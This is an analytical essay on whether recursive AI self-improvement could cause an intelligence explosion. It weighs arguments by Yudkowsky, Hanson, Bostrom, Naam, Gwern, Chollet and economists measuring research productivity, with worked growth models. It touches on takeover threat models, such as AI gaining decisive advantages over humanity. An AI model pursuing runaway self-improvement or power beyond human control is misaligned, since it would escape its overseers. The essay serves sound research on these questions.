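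He didn't claim to know when an explosion would begin, how steep the curve is near the human level, or whether early growth would be smooth or jerky. He guessed that the AI that starts one would have to be much more capable than an improved optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster), but significantly less capable than a sped-up, parallel version of the mathematician John von Neumann. He saw very little way to estimate what extra hardware alone would do. He proposed that the next step be to write each position in the debate as a set of explicit growth curves, discard those that don't fit history, and see what the rest predict. He expected this to yield a few yes-or-no answers at best, but he was confident that one of them would be yes to an explosion, because he thought history had already ruled out most of the regular curves that would prevent it. The example with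 r = 0.8 suggests that this confidence was premature.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing with Yudkowsky about this since 2008, first in a series of blog posts and then in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the in-person debate. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools that help improve one another. It plans to improve them in secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

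Hanson then gave a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should be any different.

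Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too indirect, because a better mouse did not improve its designer's brain. He wrote in 2013 that no human invention had yet let its inventors enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms their neurons run, but that an AI could make all of these changes to itself.

Yudkowsky also thought that better minds count for far more than additional ones. One example is a 1999 chess game that Kasparov won in 62 moves against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky notes that Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions, which makes his win weaker evidence. Hanson's models describe an economy of emulated human brains that grows by making more copies. Yudkowsky complained that this leaves out the most important effects. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a formal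 model doesn't mean he thinks it is negligible.

The underlying disagreement is about method. Hanson distrusts theories that nobody has tested on familiar cases, and prefers to extrapolate from earlier jumps in growth, such as those brought by farming and industry. Yudkowsky replies that human brains stayed roughly the same throughout that history, so its trends may not hold once the brains themselves start to improve.

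Hanson expects very fast growth too. In 2008 he suggested that the next jump could cut the world economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to between a week and a month. He objects mainly to the idea that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. An AI working alone might gain little from improving itself, even if thousands of AI projects that trade innovations accelerate together.

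Yudkowsky expects one project to pull ahead, partly because AIs with very different designs might be unable to use each other's improvements. Hominids left chimpanzees behind because chimpanzees couldn't acquire their genetic advances, whereas poorer countries can catch up by importing knowledge. But he accepted that sharing code had sped up progress in computer chess, and said Hanson's scenario was "not completely unthinkable".

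The dispute therefore turns less on r than it first appears. Engelbart's example does show that tools for making tools need not lead to runaway improvement. But people still did nearly all of his team's thinking, and a loop that depends this much on human thinking doesn't accelerate even if r is well above 1.

### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the question as a fraction:

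rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If the system does its own design work, optimization power rises with its intelligence, so the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes.

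In his illustration, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a system that is twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by another unit. He got this from a simplified history in which a roughly constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. Now let the system begin to contribute, starting at the same level as its human designers and rising in proportion to its intelligence. With I set to 1 at that moment and time in months, the formula becomes:

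dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × (1 + I) × I

The solution doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, matching Bostrom's figures. In Jones's terms, Bostrom assumes that β is zero, meaning that proportional improvements never get harder.

Thorstad finds little to justify the claim that returns to added intelligence stay high. Bostrom suggests that programmers could simplify and copy the first emulated human brain, train a system on far more material, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad grants that all of these would probably help, but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that an AI's general reasoning might become good enough for it to redesign itself. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will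 happen.

He also disputes the history, arguing that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold rather than staying constant. He adds that intelligence has not kept pace with hardware, since today's computers are not 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that if so, Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

The eighteenfold rise alone can't support that conclusion. Doubling the transistor count took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but it also added about three million times as many transistors. Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit of improvement, so hardware recalcitrance fell enormously by his definition. The table shows the effect of this correction. Every row starts at the same speed and assumes λ is 1.

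| Recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold increase | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I, as Bostrom assumes (β = 0) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months | 18 months |
| Falls as it did for chips (β about 0.19) | 8 months | 23 months | 23 months |
| Stays constant (β = 1) | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | never |

Thorstad's case therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. This is a serious problem for Bostrom, whose formula is about intelligence, but less serious for a model of research labour, since twice the hardware can run twice as many AI researchers even if none of them is cleverer.

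Chips are the only example from Chalmers, Yudkowsky or Bostrom that measures both progress and the effort behind it, so they are the only direct evidence here that r can be above 1. They show that improvements can get much harder to find and still come fast enough to sustain an explosion. But better chips need new factories, while the explosion Yudkowsky describes comes from better software, and none of the three gives a comparable figure for software. The hominid record gives some reason to doubt that progress stops at the human level, which makes an explosion possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

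## Computational complexity as a limit on self-improvement

The chip figures describe one technology, and the returns to AI research may be different. Some critics have looked for a more general answer in computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. They argue that designing intelligence is a problem for which this work grows quickly, so self-improvement would soon need more work than the smarter machine could do.

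### What complexity theory measures

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size of its input. For some problems it grows slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of finding out whether two whole numbers have a common factor greater than 1. Euclid's algorithm does this in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the numbers, so it needs fewer than 500 steps for two 100-digit numbers.

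The travelling salesman problem is much worse. A salesman has to visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest route. With 20 cities there are about 61 quadrillion routes, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need almost two years. One more city would raise that to almost 39 years. Cleverer exact methods are far faster, but the worst-case running time of every known one still grows exponentially with the number of cities.

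A problem is in the class P if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates the difference between checking and finding with a machine that looks for a proof of a famous conjecture among all proofs of up to a million symbols. The machine could check any one proof quickly, but the number of candidates is astronomical.

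An NP-hard problem, such as the travelling salesman problem, is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, which is equivalent to believing that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

These results usually concern algorithms that find the exact answer for every possible input, including the hardest. They describe how running time grows with the size of the input, and leave out the speed of the computer and the quality of the code.

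### McDermott's theorem

McDermott (2012) used complexity theory to argue against Chalmers, claiming that there are no "extendible methods" in Chalmers's sense unless P equals NP. An extendible method is a way of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott's version requires each improvement to produce a program that can solve larger instances of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

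Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't require solving large NP-complete problems efficiently. A program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve those problems efficiently either. Chalmers added that his argument uses extendible methods only for the step from human-level AI to something slightly better, which takes a small, finite amount of extension. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to come up with new methods.

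Chalmers made a related point against Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class. If human minds are computational, mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class. A machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein and still belong to that class.

McDermott's theorem therefore rules out something that the proponents' argument doesn't require. A stronger objection would be that machines can keep improving, but each improvement takes too many resources for the process to run away.

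### Naam's argument

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made that objection in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* in 2014. He was arguing against the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a smarter one faster than it was itself designed, until each new design takes less than a microsecond. Naam thought this was almost certainly wrong because "most real-world problems don't scale linearly".

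His main example was chemistry. To model a molecule exactly, a chemist has to solve the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, but even for the fastest and least accurate of these, the number of steps grows with the square of the molecule's size. Computing power per dollar has risen trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, and molecules are still hard to model.

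Naam then supposed, by analogy, that designing intelligence is also an n² problem. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the original version of Naam's essay, in which an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that this can't be literally right, because the AI could copy itself to produce an equally intelligent successor. In a revised version, Naam wrote that the successor would be 40 percent more intelligent than the AI, the next one 19 percent more intelligent than that, and so on, "topping out at an overall doubling".

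Naam's follow-up essay, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, includes a chart from a spreadsheet made by a reader, Paul Baumbart. In the spreadsheet, intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and an AI with an intelligence of 1 can create one with an intelligence of 2. If difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, an intelligence of 2 is four times as hard to develop as an intelligence of 1. Intelligence levelled off in every version of the spreadsheet except the one where difficulty grew linearly. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents runaway self-improvement.

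### Rebuilding the chart

The following calculation is reconstructed from these rules, not taken from Baumbart's own spreadsheet. Suppose designing an AI of level x takes x² units of work. A level-1 designer can create a level-2 AI, so it can do 4 units of work in one generation. If work is proportional to intelligence, the level-2 AI can do 8 units, enough to design an AI of level 2.83 (the square root of 8). That AI can do 11.3 units, enough for level 3.36. The next levels are 3.67 and 3.83, and the sequence approaches 4, where an AI can do 16 units of work, just enough to design another level-4 AI.

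This matches Naam's revised figures. The step from 2 to 2.83 is a gain of 41 percent, the next is a gain of 19 percent, and the limit of 4 is twice the first AI's level. His original figure of 70 percent probably came from giving the AI's successor √2, or 1.41, times the human team's intelligence, which is 71 percent of the first AI's level of 2. But the team had already built a level-2 AI, so a designer that works twice as hard should build something better than level 1.41.

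The ceiling comes from assuming that every generation gets the same amount of time and designs its successor from scratch. Neither assumption has anything to do with complexity theory. At level 4, the AI spends the whole generation recreating its own design. If each AI after the first had ten times as long to work, the ceiling would be 40 instead of 4.

A real AI could build on its own design. Suppose instead that x² is the total effort needed to reach level x, and that each generation adds to the work of earlier ones. Going from level 1 to level 2 then takes 3 units of work, so a level-1 designer does 3 units in a generation and a level-2 designer does 6. The first five levels are 1, 2, 3.16, 4.41 and 5.72. After ten generations the AI reaches level 14, compared with 3.99 if every generation starts afresh, and it never stops improving.

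The same calculation works for other powers. Let the total effort needed to reach level x be x^q. The effort needed for a small further increase is then proportional to x^(q − 1), and the AI supplies effort in proportion to x. Dividing the second by the first gives:

rate of change of x ∝ x^(2 − q)

At q = 2 this rate is constant, so intelligence grows linearly. Growth is exponential at q = 1 and explosive when q is below 1. The table compares this with Naam's rule.

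| Difficulty (q) | Every generation starts afresh | Every generation builds on the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | faster than exponential | faster than exponential |
| 1 | doubles every generation | exponential |
| 1.1 | settles at 2,048 | grows as the tenth power of time |
| 1.5 | settles at 8 | grows as the square of time |
| 2 | settles at 4 | grows linearly |
| 3 | settles at 2.83 | grows as the square root of time |

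Naam is right that there is no runaway if q is above 1, because each doubling then takes longer than the last, but he is wrong that growth must converge. Even under his rule, the ceiling at q = 1.1 is about two thousand times the starting level, which most people would consider superintelligence.

This turns Naam's objection into a claim about a quantity economists already use. His q is Jones's β with λ set to 1, and he claims that β is above 1. *Takeoff Speed* and *Why AI may not foom* use the same dividing line.

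Naam also considered exponential difficulty, where his argument is strongest. If reaching level x takes e^x units of effort, there is still no ceiling, but each further level takes about 2.7 times as much effort as the last. Going from level 10 to level 20 would multiply the total effort by about 22,000, making growth so slow that it is hard to tell apart from a plateau.

### Does complexity theory supply a value for q?

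Naam's n² comes from algorithms in chemistry, where n is the size of the molecule. The n² doesn't measure how much research it takes to make an AI twice as good at research. Even if an AI had to solve NP-hard problems to improve itself, we would still need to know how large those problems are and how much a better solution adds to its ability, neither of which follows from complexity theory.

The two kinds of difficulty can differ greatly, as they do in chip design. Finding the best arrangement of a chip's components is an NP-hard problem, and engineers have never had a fast way to solve it exactly. But the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose only eighteenfold while transistor counts rose about three-million-fold. If effort had grown with the square of the transistor count, it would have risen about nine-trillion-fold.

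Naam, who was still sceptical of an intelligence explosion in 2026, cited the chip industry as evidence against one. Intel used its processors to help design better ones, yet the doubling time stayed roughly constant. But people did most of Intel's thinking, and steady doubling is much faster than the growth in Naam's model.

Growth in computing power also keeps progress going here, as it did in the earlier case with r = 0.8. Naam says the chart includes any hardware the AI designs for itself but leaves out the general growth of computing power over time. If q is 2 and the computing power available for research doubles every two years, intelligence eventually doubles every two years too.

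### Gwern's reply

Gwern addresses a broader version of the argument, in which complexity limits not only self-improvement but also what AI can do in the world. He reconstructs it as a chain of claims:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or otherwise in a difficult complexity class.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
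4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.

Each AI would then make little difference to the world and, if their effects simply add up, so would all of them together. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows, but he considers all five claims questionable or false.

**Problems that are hard in the worst case are often easy in practice.** For example, Quicksort, a common sorting method, needs about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items in its worst case, but only about 25 million if the list is randomly ordered. It is usually faster than methods with a better worst-case guarantee.

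Many NP-hard problems are also manageable in practice. Gwern reports that people have found provably shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, by 2007 they had found a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. Satisfiability, another well-known NP-hard problem, is the problem of determining whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Rintanen in which a program took 14.5 seconds to solve a planning problem in this form with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The number of possible settings of those variables has about six million digits.

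These successes don't show that every hard problem will be easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, the worst case is often a more reliable guide than the average case unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. Approximations also have diminishing returns. Gwern grants that the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation. Naam had warned that an approximate answer may be wrong, which matters for an AI redesigning itself.

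Another way around a hard problem is to solve a different one instead. Naam listed protein folding among the problems that have stayed hard despite decades of work. Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately without simulating the physics. This seriously weakens Naam's example, though the system learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already determined experimentally.

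**Two agents can face the same complexity limit and perform very differently.** Complexity theorists ignore constant factors, such as a thousandfold speedup from running a program on specialised chips. Gwern argues that such factors can let one agent solve problems two or ten times as large as those another can solve.

Whether he is right depends on the problem. If the work grows as n², a thousandfold increase in speed allows problems about 32 times as large, and if it grows as n³, the problems can be ten times as large. But if the work doubles with every item added, the same speedup allows only about ten more items. So the claim that a better agent gains only slightly is correct for exact solutions to the hardest problems, and Gwern's argument has to rely on approximate solutions.

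In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that if P does not equal NP, that limits every ordinary computer, and plausibly the human brain as well, so it does not distinguish people from machines. He adds that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones people got from evolution, not an efficient way to solve NP-hard problems.

Mathematical problems that are hard for computers are also hard for people. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold overlooked this when he wrote that some of these problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need never fear for lack of work. Gwern adds that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of what AI does well, are computationally difficult too. The complexity results for these games concern boards of any size, though. Even on the standard board, no program plays Go perfectly,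 but a program doesn't have to play perfectly to beat every human.

**Small advantages can bring large rewards.** A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company whose profit margin is a few percent gains a great deal by cutting the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes. Gwern's chess example shows how advantages build up. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the top program in 2016, Komodo, was rated 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of about 94 percent per game. If one treats this as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. (The formula counts a draw as half a win, so the true chance of winning a game is somewhat lower.)

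Gwern makes a similar argument from animal brains. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, but doesn't seem 11 times as clever. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. He takes this as a sign that each added neuron added less intelligence than the one before. Even so, the extra intelligence was enough for humans to go to the Moon and drive many species to extinction.

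Computer security shows that an agent may not need to solve the hard problem. Modern encryption often relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Gwern, drawing on documents Edward Snowden leaked, lists ways the US National Security Agency gets around this difficulty: intercepting computers in the mail, tapping cables, stealing keys and planting weaknesses in software.

### Which replies concern self-improvement

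Gwern's points about rewards are good reasons to think that an AI only moderately better than people could have a large effect on the world, but they are much weaker evidence that recursive self-improvement would accelerate. Beating Carlsen almost every time doesn't make a program faster at designing chess programs. The computer scientist Edward Felten drew a sceptical lesson from chess, because ratings rose only steadily while computing power grew exponentially. For self-improvement to accelerate, an AI's advantage has to speed up AI research and grow by more than the difficulty of the next improvement.

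The replies about approximation and constant factors are relevant to self-improvement. AI researchers rarely need the best possible solution to a problem, so an AI that does their work can make progress without solving NP-hard problems exactly. This removes the supposed barrier, but it doesn't show that β is below 1, because a method can work well in practice and still take ever more effort to improve.

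Gwern objects to the chart because Naam holds the amount of computation fixed. One can equally well say that each doubling of intelligence requires more computation than the last, and an AI with access to more computers can supply it. This is a sound objection to a finite ceiling, but it doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, because somebody has to build the computers, and under exponential difficulty the number needed soon becomes absurdly large. Gwern doesn't think an explosion needs to go on forever, though. In his view, improvement only has to end somewhere above the human level, just as a runaway train is dangerous without approaching the speed of light.

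### Hertling's soft takeoff

The novelist William Hertling agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff, and added that limited computing power would slow an AI's attempts to improve itself. Suppose the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. It has to test them one at a time because it already occupies all of its computers. If each idea takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of testing, one round takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years.

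Hertling still expected a "soft takeoff" through copying. He guessed that there are at most a few thousand very strong human chess players, while millions of computers can run the best chess program. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers today will need about 100 in ten years and only one in twenty years. People could then run thousands of copies, or run one AI up to 10,000 times faster.

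His own figures suggest that the testing delay wouldn't last. After ten years, 10,000 computers of the newer generation could run a hundred tests at once, and a round that used to take 1.4 years would take five days. Later improvements might be harder to find, so faster testing doesn't establish that there would be an intelligence explosion either. But the speed-up doesn't depend on the AI becoming more intelligent or anyone finding a faster algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

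Chalmers makes the same point with a more extreme case. He argues that even if human intelligence were close to the best any algorithm can achieve, speed and numbers alone could produce something almost as far beyond us. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years.

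## Ideas getting harder to find and systems getting harder to improve

We might be able to estimate how fast AI research gets harder from the history of other fields, though not from complexity theory. In many of those fields, each advance has taken more people, money or specialised knowledge than the one before. Sceptics expect AI research to follow the same pattern, and infer that self-improvement will slow down.

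### The complexity brake

In October 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*, in response to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity around 2045. Kurzweil relied on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which says that computing and other information technologies improve exponentially. Allen and Greaves wrote that such laws only describe past trends and "will work until they don't". They added that faster computers aren't enough, because people also have to write more intelligent software, which would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long extracts from both sides.

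They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their argument that scientists who study a natural system more deeply need increasingly specialised knowledge to describe it, and increasingly complicated theories. Their main example was the brain. The closer researchers look, the more variation they find between neurons, so understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

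The research group AI Impacts sets out the argument step by step in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). There are three ways to get the software needed for the singularity: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Even with a perfect scan, copying a brain requires knowing how its parts behave. Allen and Greaves thought that growing complexity slowed AI research as well, so building from scratch would be no quicker. AI Impacts comments that their evidence is only qualitative. We can know that progress is slow and that there is a long way to go without knowing whether researchers will succeed by a particular date.

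Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. He thought that many unpredictable research projects add up to a regular trend, just as the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely even though nobody can predict the path of a single particle. He also argued that the trend can outlast any one technology. For example, as engineers approached the limits of shrinking vacuum tubes, the pressure to find a replacement grew.

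Kurzweil responded to the "complexity brake" argument by saying that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, but he estimated that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so most of the wiring must repeat the same patterns. Learning adds much more information, but AI systems can learn too.

Neither reply rules out a slowdown as ideas get harder to find. Particles in a gas will behave tomorrow as they do today, but researchers may have used up the easy discoveries by then. The genome limits how long a description of the brain's initial design has to be, but not how much work it takes to find one, just as a short mathematical proof can take centuries to discover.

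The main weakness in Allen and Greaves's argument is that much of AI had already advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, a point Kurzweil mentioned only in passing. That continued after 2011. Artificial neural networks borrow loosely from real neurons, but researchers have improved them mainly with better training methods, more data and more computing power. Language models now hold conversations and write software, including code for new AI systems. Their developers built them without a deep theory of cognition and understand only part of how they work.

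The brake was also an argument about how long it would take to reach human-level AI, not about what would happen afterwards. But its general idea, that each advance takes more work as people learn more, applies to both, and it can be tested without knowing anything about the brain.

### Measuring how much harder ideas get

The best-known test is by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2020. (This is the same Jones whose equation gives the threshold for r.) They treat growth as the product of two numbers:

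growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, which means β is zero. To test this, Bloom and colleagues looked for cases with good measures of both progress and effort. They estimated effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

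| Case | Measure of progress | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors on a chip | 6.8% |
| Farming | Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
| Medicine | Fewer deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Individual US firms | Company accounts | about 10% |
| Whole US economy since the 1930s | Total factor productivity (output for given labour and capital) | 5.1% |

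Research productivity in chip development fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Between 1971 and 2014 it fell eighteenfold, while the research effort that kept Moore's law going rose by the same factor.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen 41-fold across the US economy since the 1930s, because research effort has grown 23-fold while productivity growth has nearly halved. Declines within individual fields would not be enough to show an overall decline. Even if each technology runs out of easy improvements, people could keep overall research productivity steady by inventing new ones, as they did when they moved from steam power to electricity and then to semiconductors.

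Thorstad cites two more examples. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the US regulator approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. In farming, Julian Alston and colleagues reported in 2000 that research spending in developed countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent. Each dollar therefore bought a little over half as much growth as before.

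Thorstad says both declines happened because earlier researchers had already found the easier drugs and farming techniques. This is probably part of the explanation, but the drug figures alone can't establish it. The cost of an approval also depends on how much testing regulators demand, and a count of drugs doesn't measure how much each one helps patients.

The chip result has held up better than one might expect. The blog Nintil tested whether the decline came from inefficiency at Intel alone, since Intel spends far more on research than any other company in the data. Counting only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment, research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Adjusting for general inflation instead of researchers' wages made almost no difference. Nintil also cites a 2020 study that found the same decline among firms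 in Germany and China.

It would be surprising if AI research were the only field where β is zero. It is harder to tell how much of the decline comes from the ideas themselves and how much from the people looking for them.

### The burden of knowledge

Scientists have to learn what others have found before they can add to a field. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones argued that reaching the frontier of a field takes more and more learning, a problem economists call the burden of knowledge. According to Bloom and colleagues' summary of his findings, inventors were filing their first patents at older ages, and research teams had grown.

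Research productivity can fall if researchers take longer to reach the frontier of their field, even if the remaining ideas are no harder to find. Researchers who retire at 65 have 40 years to make discoveries if they reach the frontier at 25, but only 32, a fifth less, if they reach it at 33. They may also have to specialise more narrowly and spend more time coordinating with other specialists.

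Much of Allen and Greaves's complexity brake is a version of this burden, which should affect AI less than people. Every new human researcher has to learn the field from the beginning, but developers can train one AI system and copy it thousands of times without repeating the training. Thorstad grants that there is "a sliver of truth" here, because AI systems are good at maintaining large stocks of knowledge.

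Some of the burden of knowledge remains for AI researchers, because training a system on more material takes more computing power and developers have to keep it up to date with new findings. But developers can spread these costs over every copy. Estimates of β from human research include the burden of knowledge, so they are probably somewhat too high for AI researchers. The figures above don't show by how much, because they don't separate the burden from fishing-out.

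### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, made a broader argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving an AI's "brain" alone won't make it much more intelligent. No individual human has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation as a whole, with its books, computers and billions of people, may eventually do so, but he saw no reason why one AI should then be able to do the same on its own.

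Chollet also argued that recursive self-improvement is common and doesn't lead to explosive growth. Better manufacturing robots can make better robots, larger empires can afford larger armies, and richer investors can make more money. In each case, some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck, or opposition grows.

He considered science the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Scientists use their discoveries to make better tools for science, and scientific effort has grown exponentially. Yet he thought progress was only linear, with physics advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. His reasons included that training takes longer as knowledge grows and that researchers' fields get narrower.

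Yudkowsky replied to the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had claimed that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor at each step, and Yudkowsky answered that world GDP is an obvious counterexample. He also objected to treating all feedback loops alike, since those in a nuclear weapon and an investment account run at very different speeds.

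World GDP has grown exponentially, which refutes the claim that feedback always ends in linear growth. But steady exponential growth isn't an explosion, and GDP grew alongside the population and the number of researchers, so its growth doesn't show what would happen with a fixed human workforce.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science looks linear and blamed bureaucracy, as he had in 2013. He and Chollet may also be measuring progress in different units. Suppose researchers make ten discoveries every year, and each one makes a technology 1 percent better. The number of discoveries rises linearly while the technology improves exponentially. Bloom and colleagues define ideas as proportional improvements of this kind, and they note that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. So "linear progress" in Chollet's sense doesn't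 rule out exponential growth in what AI can do. Chollet's more serious point is that even a steady stream of discoveries has required ever more researchers.

Yudkowsky answered the claim that one AI can't do what took a whole civilisation by pointing to AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. People had developed the game of Go over centuries, and the program surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. This shows that a single system can overtake the accumulated work of many people. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can play enormous numbers of games quickly and each game has a clear winner. An AI researcher often has to train another AI to find out whether an idea works.

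Chollet's weakest claim is that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. If that were true, much faster researchers would hardly speed up the work. The entrepreneur Flo Crivello points out in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* that AI companies commonly offered the best researchers seven-figure pay packages. The companies would have had little reason to do so if more talent made no difference.

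Yudkowsky imagined researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who can't do new physics or biology experiments. Their computers would seem so slow that they would have to run smaller AI experiments. He guessed progress might be only 50 times faster. He also guessed that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold.

These guesses are consistent with much of Chollet's argument. If a thousand times as much research labour makes progress 50 times as fast, λ is about 0.57. With computing power fixed, a fully automated loop would then accelerate only if β were below 0.57. Yudkowsky's reply shows that Chollet hasn't proved an explosion impossible, but it doesn't establish that β is low enough for one.

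### Does rising difficulty mean slower progress?

The figures from Bloom and colleagues give an estimate of β. In Jones's equation with λ set to 1, every 1 percent rise in A reduces research productivity by about β percent, so β is the yearly percentage fall in research productivity divided by the yearly percentage growth in A.

For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year while the number of transistors grew by about 35 percent a year, so β is about 0.19. This agrees with the earlier estimate that r is about 5. For the US economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year. If the economy's productivity grew by 2 percent a year, a fairly generous assumption, β is about 2.6 and r is about 0.4.

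Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but chips are far more favourable to an intelligence explosion. A decline in research productivity means little unless it is compared with the progress researchers made over the same period.

Suppose AI systems did all the research and every doubling of A doubled the available research labour. To keep the same pace, the chip industry needed only about 14 percent more labour for each doubling than for the one before, so with 100 percent more, progress would accelerate. At the rate for the whole economy, keeping the same pace would take nearly six times as much labour for each doubling as for the last, so progress would slow down even though the labour doubled.

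Thorstad is right that Moore's law depended on a huge increase in research effort. If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, the same β implies that the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-million-fold. The extra effort came from training more engineers and spending more money, whereas in a self-improvement loop, better AI would supply at least some of it.

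These numbers are less certain than the calculation suggests. If transistor counts doubled every two years between 1995 and 2015, the eightfold rise in effort that Nintil reports gives an r of about 3.3 instead of 5. Both values are well above 1, but they are estimates for chips, not AI software. Doubling transistor counts is also very different from doubling the whole economy's productivity. Self-improvement depends on how much harder it gets to double the amount of AI research that a given set of computers can do.

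The chip record shows that r can stay high through more than twenty doublings, but a long-run average can't show that the next twenty will be as easy. Thorstad notes that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, and that most of the others thought it had already ended. An AI workforce could likewise sustain its own growth for years, until the remaining improvements were too hard for it.

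Thorstad also considers whether AI systems working as researchers could escape diminishing returns. He answers that they can't, because fishing-out "is a feature of problems, not agents". A better fisher can catch fish faster, but there will still be fewer easy fish left.

Proponents can accept this, and some of their own growth models already assume it. If fishing-out is entirely a property of the problem, β is the same whoever does the research. But a fixed β doesn't determine r, which also depends on λ, or how quickly the number of AI researchers would grow.

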